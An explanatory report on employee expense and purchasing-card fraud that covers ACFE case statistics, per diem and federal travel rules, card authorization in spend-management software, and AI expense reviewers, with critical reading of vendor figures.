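Company cards make it easier for an employee to charge the firm twice for one expense. ACFE's *Fraud Risk Exposures* describes how an employee can pay for a hotel with the company card, keep the receipt and attach it to an expense claim. The card charge and the claim each look correct, so a reviewer has to compare them to see that the firm paid twice.

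The ACFE classifies buying personal items on a company card as a billing scheme, not expense fraud, because the employee makes the firm buy something it didn't need. An employee who charges a pump for their own garden to the purchasing card commits billing fraud, whereas paying for it personally and claiming the money back would be expense fraud. AGA's *Billing Schemes*, a guide from an association of government accountants, explains that billing fraud on a card is hard to see because paying the card bill looks like the normal settlement of a debt.

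The ACFE's billing figures are a poor guide to card misuse because billing schemes also include invoices from fake suppliers and inflated invoices from real ones. These can be far larger than any purchase a card would allow.

### Small losses that last a long time

| | Expense reimbursement | Billing |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 306 | 508 |
| Share of all cases | 13% | 21% |
| Median loss | $36,000 | $90,000 |
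| Median time before detection | 18 months | 14 months |
| Typical loss per month | $1,900 | $6,400 |

Only financial statement fraud, in which someone falsifies the firm's accounts, typically lasted longer than expense fraud, and only false refunds and similar tricks at cash registers cost less per month.

In one of Wells's cases, a senior vice-president called Murphy, who earned more than half a million dollars a year, submitted at least $30,000 of false expenses over three years, or about $830 a month. He asked taxi drivers and restaurants for extra blank receipts. When the internal auditor finally pulled Murphy's whole travel file, he found several receipts from the same taxi companies on the same days and more than one receipt for the same meal.

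Spending limits do almost nothing to stop fraud on this scale. A loss of $1,900 a month is about $95 per working day, far below any sensible single-transaction limit. The full $1,900 would also fit within the unused part of the technician's monthly limit. A supervisor who reads one month's claims might not notice the fraud either, because $95 is a believable price for a dinner or a taxi to the airport.

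The better controls compare claims over several months or with other records. The ACFE suggests checking the dates of supposed business trips against the employee's days off. Internal Auditor's *On the Frontlines* lists other signs of card fraud, including late expense reports, receipts that look homemade and the same vague purpose for every purchase. Any of these could be innocent once, but a reviewer who sees them every month has good reason to ask questions.

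Such a review can be worthwhile even if few employees cheat. Suppose a supervisor spends two hours a year reviewing all of one employee's claims, which costs $96. If the review ends a typical expense fraud after six months instead of 18, it saves 12 months of losses at $1,900 a month, or $22,800. It then pays for itself if about one employee in 240 starts such a fraud each year, or one in 120 if the review misses half of these frauds. Most employees who cheat probably take less than those in the ACFE's cases, so the review might need to catch more of them to be worth the time.

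Sometimes a single receipt would reveal the fraud, but nobody reads it. In another of Wells's Journal of Accountancy cases, an accounting firm gave its errand runner signed blank cheques to buy groceries and office supplies, and he also bought himself beer and cigarettes. The till receipts listed these items, but the office manager rarely read the receipts because the amounts were small. She checked them only after the receptionist saw him putting some of the firm's supplies in his own car.

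### Who finds the fraud?

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Internal audit found 15% and management review 13%. No other method, including automated monitoring, accounted for more than 5%.

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Outsiders are probably less help in detecting expense fraud. A restaurant that has been paid for a dinner, for example, has no reason to complain and doesn't know what the diner told the employer. Colleagues may know more. Murphy's fraud was discovered because an employee who often travelled with him told the internal auditor about the blank receipts.

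Colleagues who suspect fraud need to know whom to tell. Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline or similar way to report fraud, compared with 24% of smaller ones.

Fraud awareness training could have quite a small effect on whether employees submit tips that expose fraud. The ACFE says trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit one. Its evidence is that 71% of employee whistleblowers had received training and 29% hadn't. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so about two-thirds of whistleblowers would have had training even if it made no difference.

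Frauds ended sooner when the employer was looking for them. Those found by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with seven for automated monitoring and eight for account reconciliation. Frauds that the employer learned about from the police had typically lasted 24 months. Tips, which may or may not result from the employer's efforts, came after a median of 12 months.

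Part of this difference may arise because the police are more likely to hear about large, well-hidden schemes, which an ordinary reconciliation might not have caught after eight months. The durations also cover every type of occupational fraud, so they don't show how quickly each method catches a padded expense claim.

### Losses rise with the number of people involved

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Typical loss per month |
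|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Groups took money much faster than people acting alone, though their schemes didn't usually last longer. A pair stole about $62,500 per person, only slightly more than a lone thief. The $324,000 loss for larger groups would be $108,000 each if exactly three people were involved, so the number of thieves alone doesn't seem to explain the larger loss. These groups may include everyone whose approval the firm relies on, such as the employee who orders the goods, the manager who approves the order and the supplier who sends the bill.

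It's also possible that people recruit accomplices because they have already found a chance to steal a lot. In that case, preventing collusion would save less than the table suggests.

An employee can pad an expense claim alone, because the same person incurs the cost, supplies the receipt and writes the explanation. An honest approver makes this harder, but a second signature gives no protection if the approver colludes with the employee.

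### What happens to people who are caught?

Employers dismissed 68% of the people responsible for the frauds in the study. Some of the others had already left or were allowed to resign. Ordinary employees were dismissed more often (75%) than owners and executives (52%). About 12% of owners and executives received no punishment from the organisation, compared with 2% of both ordinary employees and managers.

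Murphy, an executive, admitted submitting inflated and duplicate claims but said he was making up for unrecorded cash he had spent on the company's behalf. The board decided he was too valuable to lose and didn't discipline him. The errand runner lost his job, as did a colleague who had known about the thefts and kept quiet.

Employers referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in the 2008 edition. Of the cases they referred, 48% ended in a plea of guilty or no contest and another 24% in a conviction at trial. Prosecutors declined 14%, and courts acquitted 2% of defendants. Multiplying the referral rate by the 72% conviction rate suggests that about 39% of all cases led to a conviction. The rate for expense fraud alone is probably lower, since many employers would hesitate to report small false claims to the police.

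Among employers that didn't refer a case, 51% thought internal discipline was sufficient and 35% feared bad publicity. Employers brought civil lawsuits in only a quarter of cases, although 82% of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the employer.

Employers recovered none of the money in 56% of cases and all of it in only 15%. Catching a fraud is therefore useful mainly because it stops further losses.

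### Why these cases can't show how common fraud is

The ACFE asked certified fraud examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The study therefore excludes undetected and unsolved frauds.

Examiners reported only their largest case, and 59% of them had investigated more than five cases in the previous two years, so the study also leaves out many small frauds. If an examiner investigated five padded expense claims worth $4,000 each and one $90,000 fraud involving a fake supplier, only the fake supplier would enter the study. Expense fraud therefore probably makes up more than 13% of the frauds that examiners see, and its typical loss is probably well below $36,000.

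The ACFE's research director said an earlier edition was meant to examine reported cases, not to measure whether fraud was increasing, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly One-Third Of Expense Fraud Committed By Executive Management*.

The 2026 edition's best-known claim is that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. This figure is the examiners' opinion, not a total of measured losses. The ACFE applied it to the world's economic output of $111 trillion and got more than $5.5 trillion a year. The losses in its actual cases total less than 0.1% of that amount.

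Surveys of ordinary businesses better measure how common fraud is. Ipsos' *Economic Crime Survey 2024*, which the British government commissioned, covered 3,477 UK businesses with employees. Of these, 27% had experienced fraud in the previous 12 months, according to Fraud Intelligence's *Over one in four UK businesses experienced fraud in last 12 months*. That includes fraud by outsiders, so the share defrauded by their own employees can be at most 27%.

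The government has also estimated that fraud costs businesses in England and Wales £0.8 billion a year in money lost to fraudsters and lost output, according to Professional Security. That is far less than 5% of their revenue, because £0.8 billion is 5% of £16 billion, and the supermarket chain Tesco alone has more revenue than that. Businesses can't report fraud they don't know about, but they would have to be missing nearly all of it for the 5% figure to be right.

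### Do controls reduce the losses?

The ACFE looked at 18 controls and found that organisations with each one had lower median losses than those without it. For example, the median loss was $74,000 at organisations that did surprise audits and $149,000 at those that didn't. Frauds also lasted eight months instead of 16.

These comparisons don't show how much any one control helps, because organisations that have surprise audits, for example, often have many other controls too, and the comparisons don't adjust for those. On average, losses were 37% lower where a control was present. If every control caused a separate 37% reduction, adopting all 18 would cut a $150,000 loss to about $37, which is implausible.

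Better detection can also lower the median loss without preventing any theft. If a firm starts to find $5,000 frauds that it used to miss, its median known fraud becomes smaller, even if the $200,000 frauds continue as before. Surprise audits quite plausibly shorten frauds, but an experiment that introduced them at randomly chosen offices would be much stronger evidence.

### How much card spending is misused?

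There doesn't seem to be an independent estimate of employee misuse as a share of card spending. The 0.006% figure for cities and counties was self-reported.

IOFM's *Five Practices to Prevent P-Card Misuse and Fraud* (2019) cites a survey in which 27.7% of respondents had ever witnessed purchasing card misuse and 16.9% had ever been victims of fraud. IOFM, a trade institute for finance staff, presents these figures as proof that card programmes are highly reliable. But the figures treat seeing a colleague buy lunch on the wrong card the same as seeing one steal $600,000, so they can't show how much money employers lose.

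## How do travel policies decide what is reasonable to spend?

An employee can waste money on a business trip without lying. A $25 dinner and a $90 dinner are both genuine expenses, so a company's travel policy has to settle how much is too much. The company can pay a fixed per diem (a daily allowance that doesn't depend on what the traveller spends), repay actual costs up to a cap, or repay whatever the receipts show. It can also tell employees to spend reasonably and have a reviewer judge whether they did.

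### Who pays for an extra $30 dinner?

Suppose a firm allows $80 a day for meals, one of five federal rates listed in PayrollOrg's *Federal Per Diem Rates Updated for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A traveller can eat well enough for $60, or choose a restaurant where dinner costs $30 more and spend $90 that day.

| Policy | Firm pays on a $60 day | Firm pays on a $90 day | Extra dinner costs the firm | Extra dinner costs the traveller |
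|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed per diem of $80 | $80 | $80 | $0 | $30 |
| Actual cost, capped at $80 | $60 | $80 | $20 | $10 |
| Actual cost with receipts | $60 | $90 | $30 | $0 |
| Reasonable cost | $60 | $60 to $90 | $0 to $30 | $0 to $30, depending on the reviewer |

With the per diem, a traveller who chooses the more expensive restaurant gives up the $20 they would have kept and pays another $10. This gives them a good reason to choose the cheaper one, but the firm gets none of the saving. On a $60 day, the firm pays $20 more than it would under the other policies.

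With the cap, the firm pays the first $20 of the better dinner, so the traveller has little reason to economise until the day's total reaches $80. If every traveller spends up to the cap, the cap costs the firm as much as the per diem, plus the time someone spends on receipts. At the supervisor's $48 an hour, five minutes on receipts per day of travel costs $4, so the cap is cheaper than the per diem only if the average daily claim is below $76.

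A traveller who is always repaid in full has no financial reason to hold back. If the policy repays only reasonable spending, the incentive to hold back depends on what the traveller expects the reviewer to do. For example, if a better dinner costs $30 more and there is a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer will refuse the extra $30, choosing it costs the traveller $3 on average.

Another option is for the employer and the traveller to share the cost. *A Mechanism Design Approach to Allocating Travel Funds* (2021) proposes repaying university staff a proportion of their travel costs, so that those who spend less also pay less. At 80%, the extra dinner would cost the traveller $6 and the employer $24. This seems fair for an optional conference, but less fair for a technician sent to repair a boiler.

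Employees also benefit personally from a dinner they buy for themselves, unlike a water pump they buy for the company. Theory suggests that this justifies tighter limits. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) models a headquarters that sets spending caps for its managers. The best cap falls as the managers' possible personal gains from spending rise, at least when headquarters can also use pay to encourage restraint.

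### Federal per diems and the tax rules

The US government uses a fixed allowance for meals and a cap for hotels. GSA's *FY 2027 per diem highlights* gives a standard rate of $181 a day for the year starting October 2026, with $68 for meals and incidentals and up to $113 for lodging. This rate applies to most of the 48 contiguous states, and 295 more expensive areas have higher rates.

Under GSA's *Federal Travel Regulation* (2025), a traveller who pays $90 for a room is reimbursed $90, but one who spends only $30 on food still receives the full $68 meal allowance. The allowance falls to 75% on the first and last days, so a traveller on a three-day trip at the $80 daily rate receives $60 + $80 + $60 = $200. Travellers must deduct meals provided by the government or a conference from the allowance, but not a hotel's free breakfast.

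If the rate is too low, an agency can agree, usually in advance, to repay actual costs up to 300% of that rate, or $543 a day at the standard rate. The traveller must then itemise every meal and supply receipts for all lodging and for any meal over $75.

Since fiscal year 2005, GSA has based its lodging rates on average hotel prices less 5%, so an average of $119 would give a rate of about $113. How restrictive these caps are can vary by city. *New lodging per diem rates for work travel are out* (Local News 8, 2026) reports that in Aurora, Colorado, 96% of the hotel rates in one booking company's searches were under the new cap, and that in Arlington, Texas, the cap would cover a four-star hotel.

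*Per Diem Rates*, from the American hotel industry's trade association, AHLA, notes that many private firms use the federal rate as a guide for their own travel policies. The industry has had some influence over this limit on its customers' spending, because AHLA successfully lobbied for changes to the calculation for 2021 and 2022, when few people were travelling and room prices had fallen.

Private firms also have a tax reason to follow the federal rates. Under what US tax law calls an accountable plan, money that an employer pays for documented business expenses doesn't count as the employee's taxable income. Employees normally need receipts for lodging and for other expenses of $75 or more. If they receive a per diem up to the official rate, they don't have to prove the amount they spent, as Thomson Reuters' *IRS announces special per diem rates for travel away from home* explains, but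 they must still show when, where and why they travelled. If the firm pays $100 a day for meals where the official rate is $80, only $80 counts as proved, and the employee has to account for the other $20 or pay tax on it.

Firms can also use two simpler daily rates, one for expensive places and one for everywhere else. These were $319 and $225 in the year to September 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS keeps per diem rates unchanged for business travel year*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sets the rates in an annual notice and issued the latest one in September 2026, as Cohn reported in *IRS sets per diem rates for travelers for 2026-2027* (2026).

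### The "prudent person" test

The Federal Acquisition Regulation sets a reasonableness standard for contractors that bill the US government for their costs. Under *31.201-3 Determining reasonableness*, a cost is reasonable if, in both kind and amount, it is no more than "a prudent person in the conduct of competitive business" would incur.

Suppose a contractor charges the government $140 a day for an engineer's hire car, and an auditor reviews the bill six months later. The auditor can first ask whether a hire car was an ordinary and necessary cost of the job, which it probably was if the engineer had to visit four sites. The auditor can then compare the rate with what other hire companies charged in that city on those dates and what the contractor paid on earlier trips. Significant departures from a contractor's established practices count against it, so a firm that normally pays $60 would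 have to justify paying $140. The regulation also mentions arm's-length bargaining, which would matter if the engineer's brother owned the car.

The contractor can't use its own payment as proof that the cost was reasonable. Once a contracting officer challenges the $140, the contractor has to show that the amount was reasonable, perhaps with an email showing that all the cheaper cars were taken. Without such evidence, the government could accept $60 and refuse the other $80.

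A fair auditor also has to ignore anything the engineer couldn't have known, such as a price cut the next day. Cardholders therefore have good reason to write down why they chose a seller at the time of the purchase.

The Defense Contract Audit Agency objected to $1.1 billion of the $186 billion of contractors' incurred costs it audited in fiscal year 2023, or 0.6%, according to *The importance of FAR 31.201-3 Determining Reasonableness*, an article by the consultancy Redstone GCI. This figure covers objections of every kind, not just those to unreasonable prices. The low share may mean that contractors are careful, or that auditors find it hard to show that a price was unreasonable.

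### Do employees take advantage of limits?

Going by the dinner example, spending should drift up towards a cap, but nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by raising the meal cap in only some offices. The nearest evidence is about receipt thresholds, the amounts below which employees can claim an expense without a receipt. *I've Got Your Number* (Journal of Accountancy, 1999) reports that one company with a $25 threshold had an abnormal number of travel claims for exactly $24.50.

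Iyengar (2008), in *Audits and Business Controls Related to Receipt Rules*, looked for this habit in 112,116 cash expenses that 3,265 employees of one organisation claimed in a year. The threshold was again $25. The test checked whether each employee's claims below $25 were suspiciously high on average compared with everyone else's. It flagged 137 employees, about 4%. One of them had clusters of meals and taxi fares just under the threshold, as well as many claims for exactly $10, $15 or $20. Audit and control staff confirmed many of the flagged cases, but not all 137 employees were proven to have cheated. A more general test, based on how often each first digit normally appears in financial data, flagged 1,357 employees, far too many to investigate.

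Iyengar also simulated 1,000 employees, 20 of whom padded their small claims. On average, the new test found 8.7 of the 20 and flagged no honest employees. The first-digit test found 11.2 but also flagged about 55 honest employees. The new test would probably do worse in a real firm, because the simulated honest employees all had the same pattern of expenses, whereas some real ones travel to cities where taxis cost more. It also can't detect padding that is equally common among all employees, because it compares each employee with the average.

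These figures allow a rough check on whether a $25 threshold is sensible. The employees averaged 34 claims a year, and one who claimed $24.50 for each of 34 taxi rides that cost $15 would gain $323. If all 137 suspects did this, the loss would average about $14 per employee. Spending a minute on each of 34 receipts would cost $27 per employee, so the threshold looks worthwhile despite the abuse. But the test missed more than half of the simulated cheats. If it missed the same share of real ones, the average loss would be about $31, and the firm would do slightly better to ask for every receipt. Even then, an employee like Murphy could fill in blank receipts from taxi drivers.

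The most detailed accounts of fixed per diems come from health workers in African countries. *How are health professionals earning their living in Malawi?* describes staff who ate a heavy breakfast or lunch when the conference package included it, then bought only a light meal later to keep more of the allowance. Some also overestimated fuel costs in their claims. This fits the dinner example, since staff spent less when they could keep what was left of a fixed allowance and claimed too much when someone else would repay them.

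A per diem that leaves money over also gives people a reason to travel. *Opening the ‘black box’ of collaborative improvement*, a qualitative study in Uganda, found that saved per diems sometimes came to around a third of a health worker's monthly income. Staff who hadn't attended the paid meetings were reluctant to do the extra work that followed from them. In a Kenyan survey, *Human resource capacity for information management in selected public healthcare facilities*, 104 respondents (85.9%) considered the per diem an important factor in training. *Meeting the challenges posed by per diem in development projects*, a review of the research, uses the term "perdiemitis" for the problem. But interviews and opinions can't show how many trips were unnecessary, and keeping $20 a day would tempt a well-paid engineer much less.

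### Hotels and the official rate

Hotels also know the cap, and many use the federal per diem as guidance when setting a special government rate. They also decide which guests qualify for it, according to Hospitality Net's *What Happens When Government Per Diems Change?*. If a hotel normally charges $140, a government rate of $113 is a discount. But a hotel that would otherwise charge $95 could use the same rate to charge a federal guest $18 more, and the guest would have no financial reason to object.

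Competition sometimes prevents this. The Heritage Park Inn in Kissimmee, Florida, charged walk-in customers $64.99 a night and government guests $49, according to Skift (2012).

Hotels can stop offering a government rate when the cap is too low. CoStar's *US hotels could shut off government rates* discusses this possibility after the standard lodging rate rose by only $2, to $98, for fiscal year 2023. Average prices at upper-midscale hotels had risen from $120.55 to $137.42. Hospitality Net's *Plying the Per Diems* advises hotels to pursue government travellers where the per diem is rising much faster than market prices, and to consider taking fewer where it lags.

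All of this is trade reporting and advice, so it shows that hotels pay attention to the cap but not how much the cap changes prices. A better study would compare what government and other guests paid for similar rooms before and after the rate changed.

### When is a precise rule better than a standard?

A precise rule is easy to check, because a reviewer needs no knowledge of restaurants to see that a $90 meal exceeds an $80 limit. But $80 may be generous in a small town and too little next to a conference centre. People can also aim just below a fixed threshold, as with the $24.50 claims.

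A reasonableness standard can allow for a late flight or a city full of trade fair visitors. But somebody has to judge each claim, and two reviewers may disagree about the same dinner. The traveller, or an AI agent booking on the firm's behalf, can't be sure beforehand what the reviewer will accept.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 days of employee travel a year. Spending five minutes reviewing each day's claims would cost $4,000 in reviewers' time. If the firm instead paid a fixed $80 a day and spent 15 minutes reviewing each request for more, 50 requests would cost $600 to review. The federal system works roughly like this. But 400 requests would cost $4,800, more than reviewing every claim. Rules therefore suit frequent, similar expenses such as meals and hotel nights, while a standard applied case by case makes more sense for contractors' costs, which vary widely.

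Writing down the exceptions makes rules long. The old federal travel rules had a separate provision for laundry on trips of at least four nights, although the government spent less than $100,000 a year on it. Some agencies thought they had to pay, even though the rules used the word "may". GSA's rewrite in December 2025 removed the laundry provision, cut 394 pages (46% of the total) and left more decisions to agencies. For example, GSA no longer ranks means of transport by preference, and each agency picks whichever is most advantageous to the government.

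GSA estimated that shorter rules would save $137,529 worth of reading time in the first year and $68,765 worth in each of the next nine, for the 625 employees who need to know them. The estimate leaves out the time that agencies will spend on their new decisions. At $71.35 an hour, the rate GSA used for most of these readers, $68,765 equals about 964 hours. Fewer than 4,000 extra 15-minute discussions a year across the executive branch would offset that annual saving.

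The rewrite kept the general ban on first and business class travel, with its exceptions, but ended the requirement that agencies report such travel each year. GSA had introduced the requirement on GAO's recommendation, after GAO found improper and abusive use of premium travel. GSA now argues that abuse appears to be rare, because premium travel is less than 0.2% of federal airline spending. But the reports may have helped keep abuse rare, and without them GSA will find it harder to notice an increase.

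## How does spend-management software enforce policy at the moment of purchase?

Spend-management software issues cards, applies the firm's policy to each charge, and collects receipts and approvals. It can decline some purchases while the employee is still at the till. A reviewer who reads receipts after a trip can see that a $90 dinner broke an $80 limit, but only after the money has been spent.

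By 2020, PYMNTS was reporting on spend-management platforms that collected requests and approvals before a purchase and set each card's controls to match the policy. Carnegie Mellon University still uses the older method of reviewing expenses after paying them. After each month closes, its auditors get a file of the expense reports paid that month and use data analysis to choose a sample of risky ones. Typical findings include missing receipts, weak explanations and personal items.

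An automatic check costs almost nothing per charge, but wrong refusals cost money. Suppose a rule declines 30 charges of $240 each, and each wrong refusal wastes 15 minutes of an employee's time, worth $12. The rule saves $2,400 and wastes $240 if ten of the purchases were bad, but saves $240 and wastes $348 if only one was.

### A $240 charge in two seconds

Suppose the technician now works for a firm that uses this software. The card allows up to $500 per charge at hardware and industrial suppliers, and $700 remains in the month's repair budget. The technician tries to pay $240 for a pump.

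The supplier's request goes to the company that processes the firm's cards. Stripe is one such processor, and its guide *Issuing authorizations* explains that if the charge passes the usual checks on the card, the account and its limits, Stripe can ask the firm's own server whether to approve it. The server might check the repair budget or whether the technician is on holiday.

The server has two seconds to answer. Slash, another card platform, allows 1.5 seconds. The server can approve or decline the charge. Increase, a third platform, also lets it approve a smaller amount if the seller's system supports that.

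If the answer is late, the processor approves or declines the purchase according to a default the firm chose beforehand. Approving by default means that a server fault switches off the firm's own checks, while declining by default means that the same fault could leave an employee unable to pay for a hotel room.

A computer can look up a budget in two seconds, but a manager can't read and consider a message that quickly, so any human judgement has to come before or after the purchase.

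After approval, the software prompts the technician for a receipt and a short explanation. Some systems do this immediately. SAP Concur, a widely used travel and expense system, can notify employees as they use certain cards (Hamlin, 2026, *SAP showcases new AI, integrated travel and expense enhancements, and global partnerships*). The software then matches the receipt to the charge, suggests an accounting code and sends any exceptions to a reviewer.

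### What the software knows when it decides

Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to cards for AI agents, includes a sample of the data that the firm's server receives. The sample shows a $99 charge, the seller's name, category code, city and country, and notes that the firm attached to the card when creating it. It doesn't list any items.

| Question | At the moment of payment | Later |
|---|---|---|
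| How much? | The amount the seller requests | The final amount |
| Who is selling? | Name, category and place | The same, plus the receipt |
| Who is buying? | The card and its holder | The same |
| Is there money in the budget? | Yes, if the firm keeps its records current | The same |
| Which items? | Usually unknown | A detailed receipt, or data from the seller |
| What for? | Unknown, unless someone recorded it beforehand | The employee's explanation |
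| Did they arrive? | Unknown | Someone has to look |

Suppose the technician spends $240 at the pump supplier: $150 on seals for the office boiler and $90 on a pump for a garden pond. The software approves the charge because the card is active, the seller is in an allowed category, and the total is below both the $500 limit and the remaining budget. The receipt also matches the charge exactly. Even an itemised receipt may not reveal the problem, because a small pump looks like a normal purchase for somebody who repairs buildings.

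Other personal purchases are easier to spot afterwards. In *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews*, Ramp, which sells cards and spend-management software, describes personal items in a business order from Amazon and a subscription to the dating app Hinge on a card meant for software. A rule based only on the type of seller could plausibly let the Hinge subscription through, because a dating app is also software.

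### Advance requests and item-level data

The firm can supply some of the missing information by asking for a request before the purchase. The technician writes that the north building needs a $240 pump from a named supplier, and the supervisor approves it. The software then creates a single-use virtual card for the purchase. The card's notes can include the request number and the allowed seller, so the server can compare them with the charge within the two seconds it has.

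The technician could still use the card to buy the pond pump, and asking first takes time. If the technician and supervisor each spend five minutes on the request, and their time costs $48 an hour, the request costs $8. That leaves $19 of the $27 that a card might save over a purchase order, but if a card saves only $5, the request costs more than the card saves. A firm could reasonably require requests for large or unusual purchases and let people buy printer paper without one.

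Item-level data would help with the mixed Amazon order, but even when sellers submit it, it can arrive too late to stop the purchase. With some fleet cards, for example, Stripe receives details about the fuel only after the driver has filled the tank.

A firm can see the items earlier if employees order through a website where the firm controls approvals. *Expense management as a financial control strategy in procurement* (Cooley, 2026), a guide from Amazon Business, argues for moving controls into the purchasing process because most expense tools only react to spending. Amazon would benefit if firms took this advice, but the argument is sound, because a manager who sees the basket before payment can question the second pump before the firm buys it.

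### When the final charge is higher

A card limit applies to the amount the seller first asks for, but the seller may later collect more. Card networks allow this so that, for example, a customer can add a tip after the restaurant has checked the card. *Handle Overcaptures*, a guide from another card issuer, Airwallex, lists how far the final charge can exceed the approved amount.

| Purchase | Permitted excess | Example |
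|---|---|---|
| Restaurant or taxi | 20% | $80 can become $96 |
| Hotel | 15% | $113 can become $129.95 |
| Online purchase by the cardholder | 15% | $240 can become $276 |
| Car hire | 15% or $75, whichever is greater | $140 can become $215 |

Airwallex has to honour these charges even if they exceed the firm's limit. To be sure of paying no more than $240 online, a firm would have to set the limit at about $208, but the card would then decline the $240 pump.

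In Stripe's example of an overcharge, a seller gets approval for $75 and collects $92. The firm's software can compare the two amounts and dispute the extra $17, but the firm must submit the dispute within 110 days of the charge clearing.

Cancelling the card doesn't stop a charge the firm has already approved. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending controls and the card's status don't apply when the seller collects the money. Hotels, airlines and car hire companies can collect up to 31 days after approval, by which time the employee may have left the firm.

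Sellers can sometimes collect money after a card is declined, or without requesting authorization. *Spending card (negative balance)*, a help page from the spend-management company Procurify, warns that these forced charges can push a card's balance below zero. In notes for the card programme HCB, the developer sampoder says that the programme can't block such charges and can only dispute fraudulent ones. Some are legitimate, such as a charge for food on an aircraft without an internet connection.

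Petrol pumps need approval before anyone knows the price. Stripe receives a request for $1 and holds $100 by default. At some pumps the firm can approve a lower maximum, such as $50, but at others it has to accept the standard amount or refuse the purchase.

### Wrong categories and personal money

A category rule relies on the seller's category code being correct. If the pump supplier used to be a garden centre and still has its old code, a firm that blocks garden centres will decline a legitimate pump purchase. Someone then has to make an exception and, as the National Archives found, may forget to remove it.

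A correct merchant category code can also let through a purchase the firm meant to block. Suppose a firm allows hotels but blocks restaurants, and a traveller orders a $20 dinner from room service. The hotel can ask to add $20 to its original hold, which reaches the firm's server as a request from a hotel. Lists of named sellers are more precise than categories, but someone has to keep them up to date.

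If the software declines a purchase, employees can also pay with their own money and claim it back. The firm can still refuse the claim, but tricks like Murphy's blank taxi receipts become possible again. An easy defence would be to flag any claim that closely matches a recently declined charge. Nobody seems to have published how often employees pay this way after a decline.

Strict rules may encourage some cheating. In an undated survey of business travellers by Emburse, which sells expense software, the most common reason for expense fraud was to make up for small expenses that the employee couldn't claim. More than two-thirds of the time, the false amount was under $50 per report.

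### Managers who approve everything

Even if software sends every exception to a manager, it can't make the manager read them. Journal of Accountancy described a fraud at a food company in 2016, after which the company had to give its approvers guidelines for proper, meaningful approvals.

Ramp had the same problem when it built an AI reviewer. It needed examples of correct decisions to test the AI against, and its customers' past approvals were unreliable. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* (2025) says that finance teams were often lenient and approved expenses that seemed reasonable but broke the policy. ZenML's *Agentic Workflow Automation for Financial Operations* (2026), a summary of a talk about Ramp's systems, adds that some approvers didn't know the policy, trusted their staff without checking or made lazy decisions, particularly at weekends. Ramp's own staff ended up labelling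 expenses with the correct decision, either approve or reject.

Ramp profits from the idea that managers are poor reviewers, which is a reason for some caution about its account. But the account is consistent with findings from the federal audits, such as the postmaster's dating-site charges. Managers are also sometimes right to be lenient, because they may know something the policy can't anticipate, such as that every cheaper restaurant was full.

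### How AI reviews employees' expenses

Several large platforms now sell AI reviewers built on language models. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* describes a reviewer that compares each card charge or reimbursement claim with the employer's written policy. It can use the receipt, item names, trip details, the list of people at a dinner and the employee's explanation. It recommends approval, rejection or human review, and cites the part of the policy it used. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent*, the reviewer also checks for duplicate receipts, repeat violations and unusual spending, and compares flight and hotel prices with market prices where it can.

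Firms decide how much the AI can approve alone. According to ZenML, Ramp started by having the AI handle coffee bought for colleagues, and customers later asked for automatic approval of low-stakes purchases, such as those under $20. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* now lists automatic approval below a set amount, such as $1,000, as a common configuration. Firms can also set fixed dollar limits and block sellers, and the AI can't override either rule.

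Other companies divide the work between several AI tools:

- Brex has an assistant that fetches receipts and writes explanations for employees, an audit tool that ranks possible violations by risk, and a review tool that approves low-risk expenses and follows up on the rest.
- SAP Concur announced one tool that drafts the expense report and another that checks receipts before the employee submits it. Both were in an early-adopter programme when Hamlin described them. Administrators would also be able to write audit rules in ordinary language.
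- Corpay, a business payments company, began rolling out tools in September 2026 that flag unusual spending, create expenses by voice and assign accounting codes, as Bacudo (2026), in *Corpay adds AI agents to spend management platform*, reported.

Customers' notices describe a more cautious use. UCSF, a university in California, told staff that Concur's software would work with Concur's human auditors and send problems back to the employee, while clean reports would still go to the usual approvers. In *SAP Concur Verify Pilot Implementation* (2026), SLAC, a US national laboratory, announced that it would run an AI receipt check on all domestic expense reports as the first step of approval, starting with a limited pilot in the background.

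Most of this review happens before a reimbursement claim is paid but after a card purchase is made, so it can prevent improper reimbursements but only detect improper card purchases. Brex advertises enforcement at the point of purchase, but AI can't check the receipt at that point because it doesn't exist yet.

Having AI both write and review the explanation is a more serious weakness. If an assistant drafts "replacement pump for office building" from a pump supplier's charge, the technician only has to accept it, and the reviewer gets a plausible purpose but no new information. Firms should probably make employees explain larger purchases in their own words before showing them a suggestion.

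AI review also gives firms a reason to write precise rules. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* analysed 10,000 expense policies and found a daily meal cap in 66% and an allowed flight price in only 7%. Firms with vague policies had about twice as many expenses sent for human review. Ramp therefore recommends dollar amounts instead of words like "reasonable". Fixed limits reduce human review, though employees can spend just below them.

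Employees may not know all the rules, however, because the AI in Ramp's system uses a separate policy from the one they read. The AI's policy can contain hidden notes, and employees get no notice when it changes. Hiding a note about which job titles can claim a phone bill makes sense, but employees won't spend less because of a hidden limit until the software starts rejecting their claims.

### Does the software save money?

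Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell the software. Ramp says early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% with more than 99% accuracy. Brex claims 98% compliance but doesn't explain how it measured this.

Accuracy is a poor measure when most purchases are fine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 expenses are improper, the same 2% that GAO estimated for federal micropurchases. A reviewer that approves everything is 98% accurate. A reviewer that catches ten of the improper expenses and wrongly flags none of the others is 99% accurate, but still misses half of the improper ones. Ramp's AI reviews more than a million expenses a month, so a 1% error rate would mean more than 10,000 mistakes a month.

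Ramp's staff labeled the cases in its test sets using only information in Ramp's system. If the technician's receipt and explanation look right, the correct label for the pond pump is "approve". A test like this can show whether the AI applies the policy to the records, but not whether the records are true.

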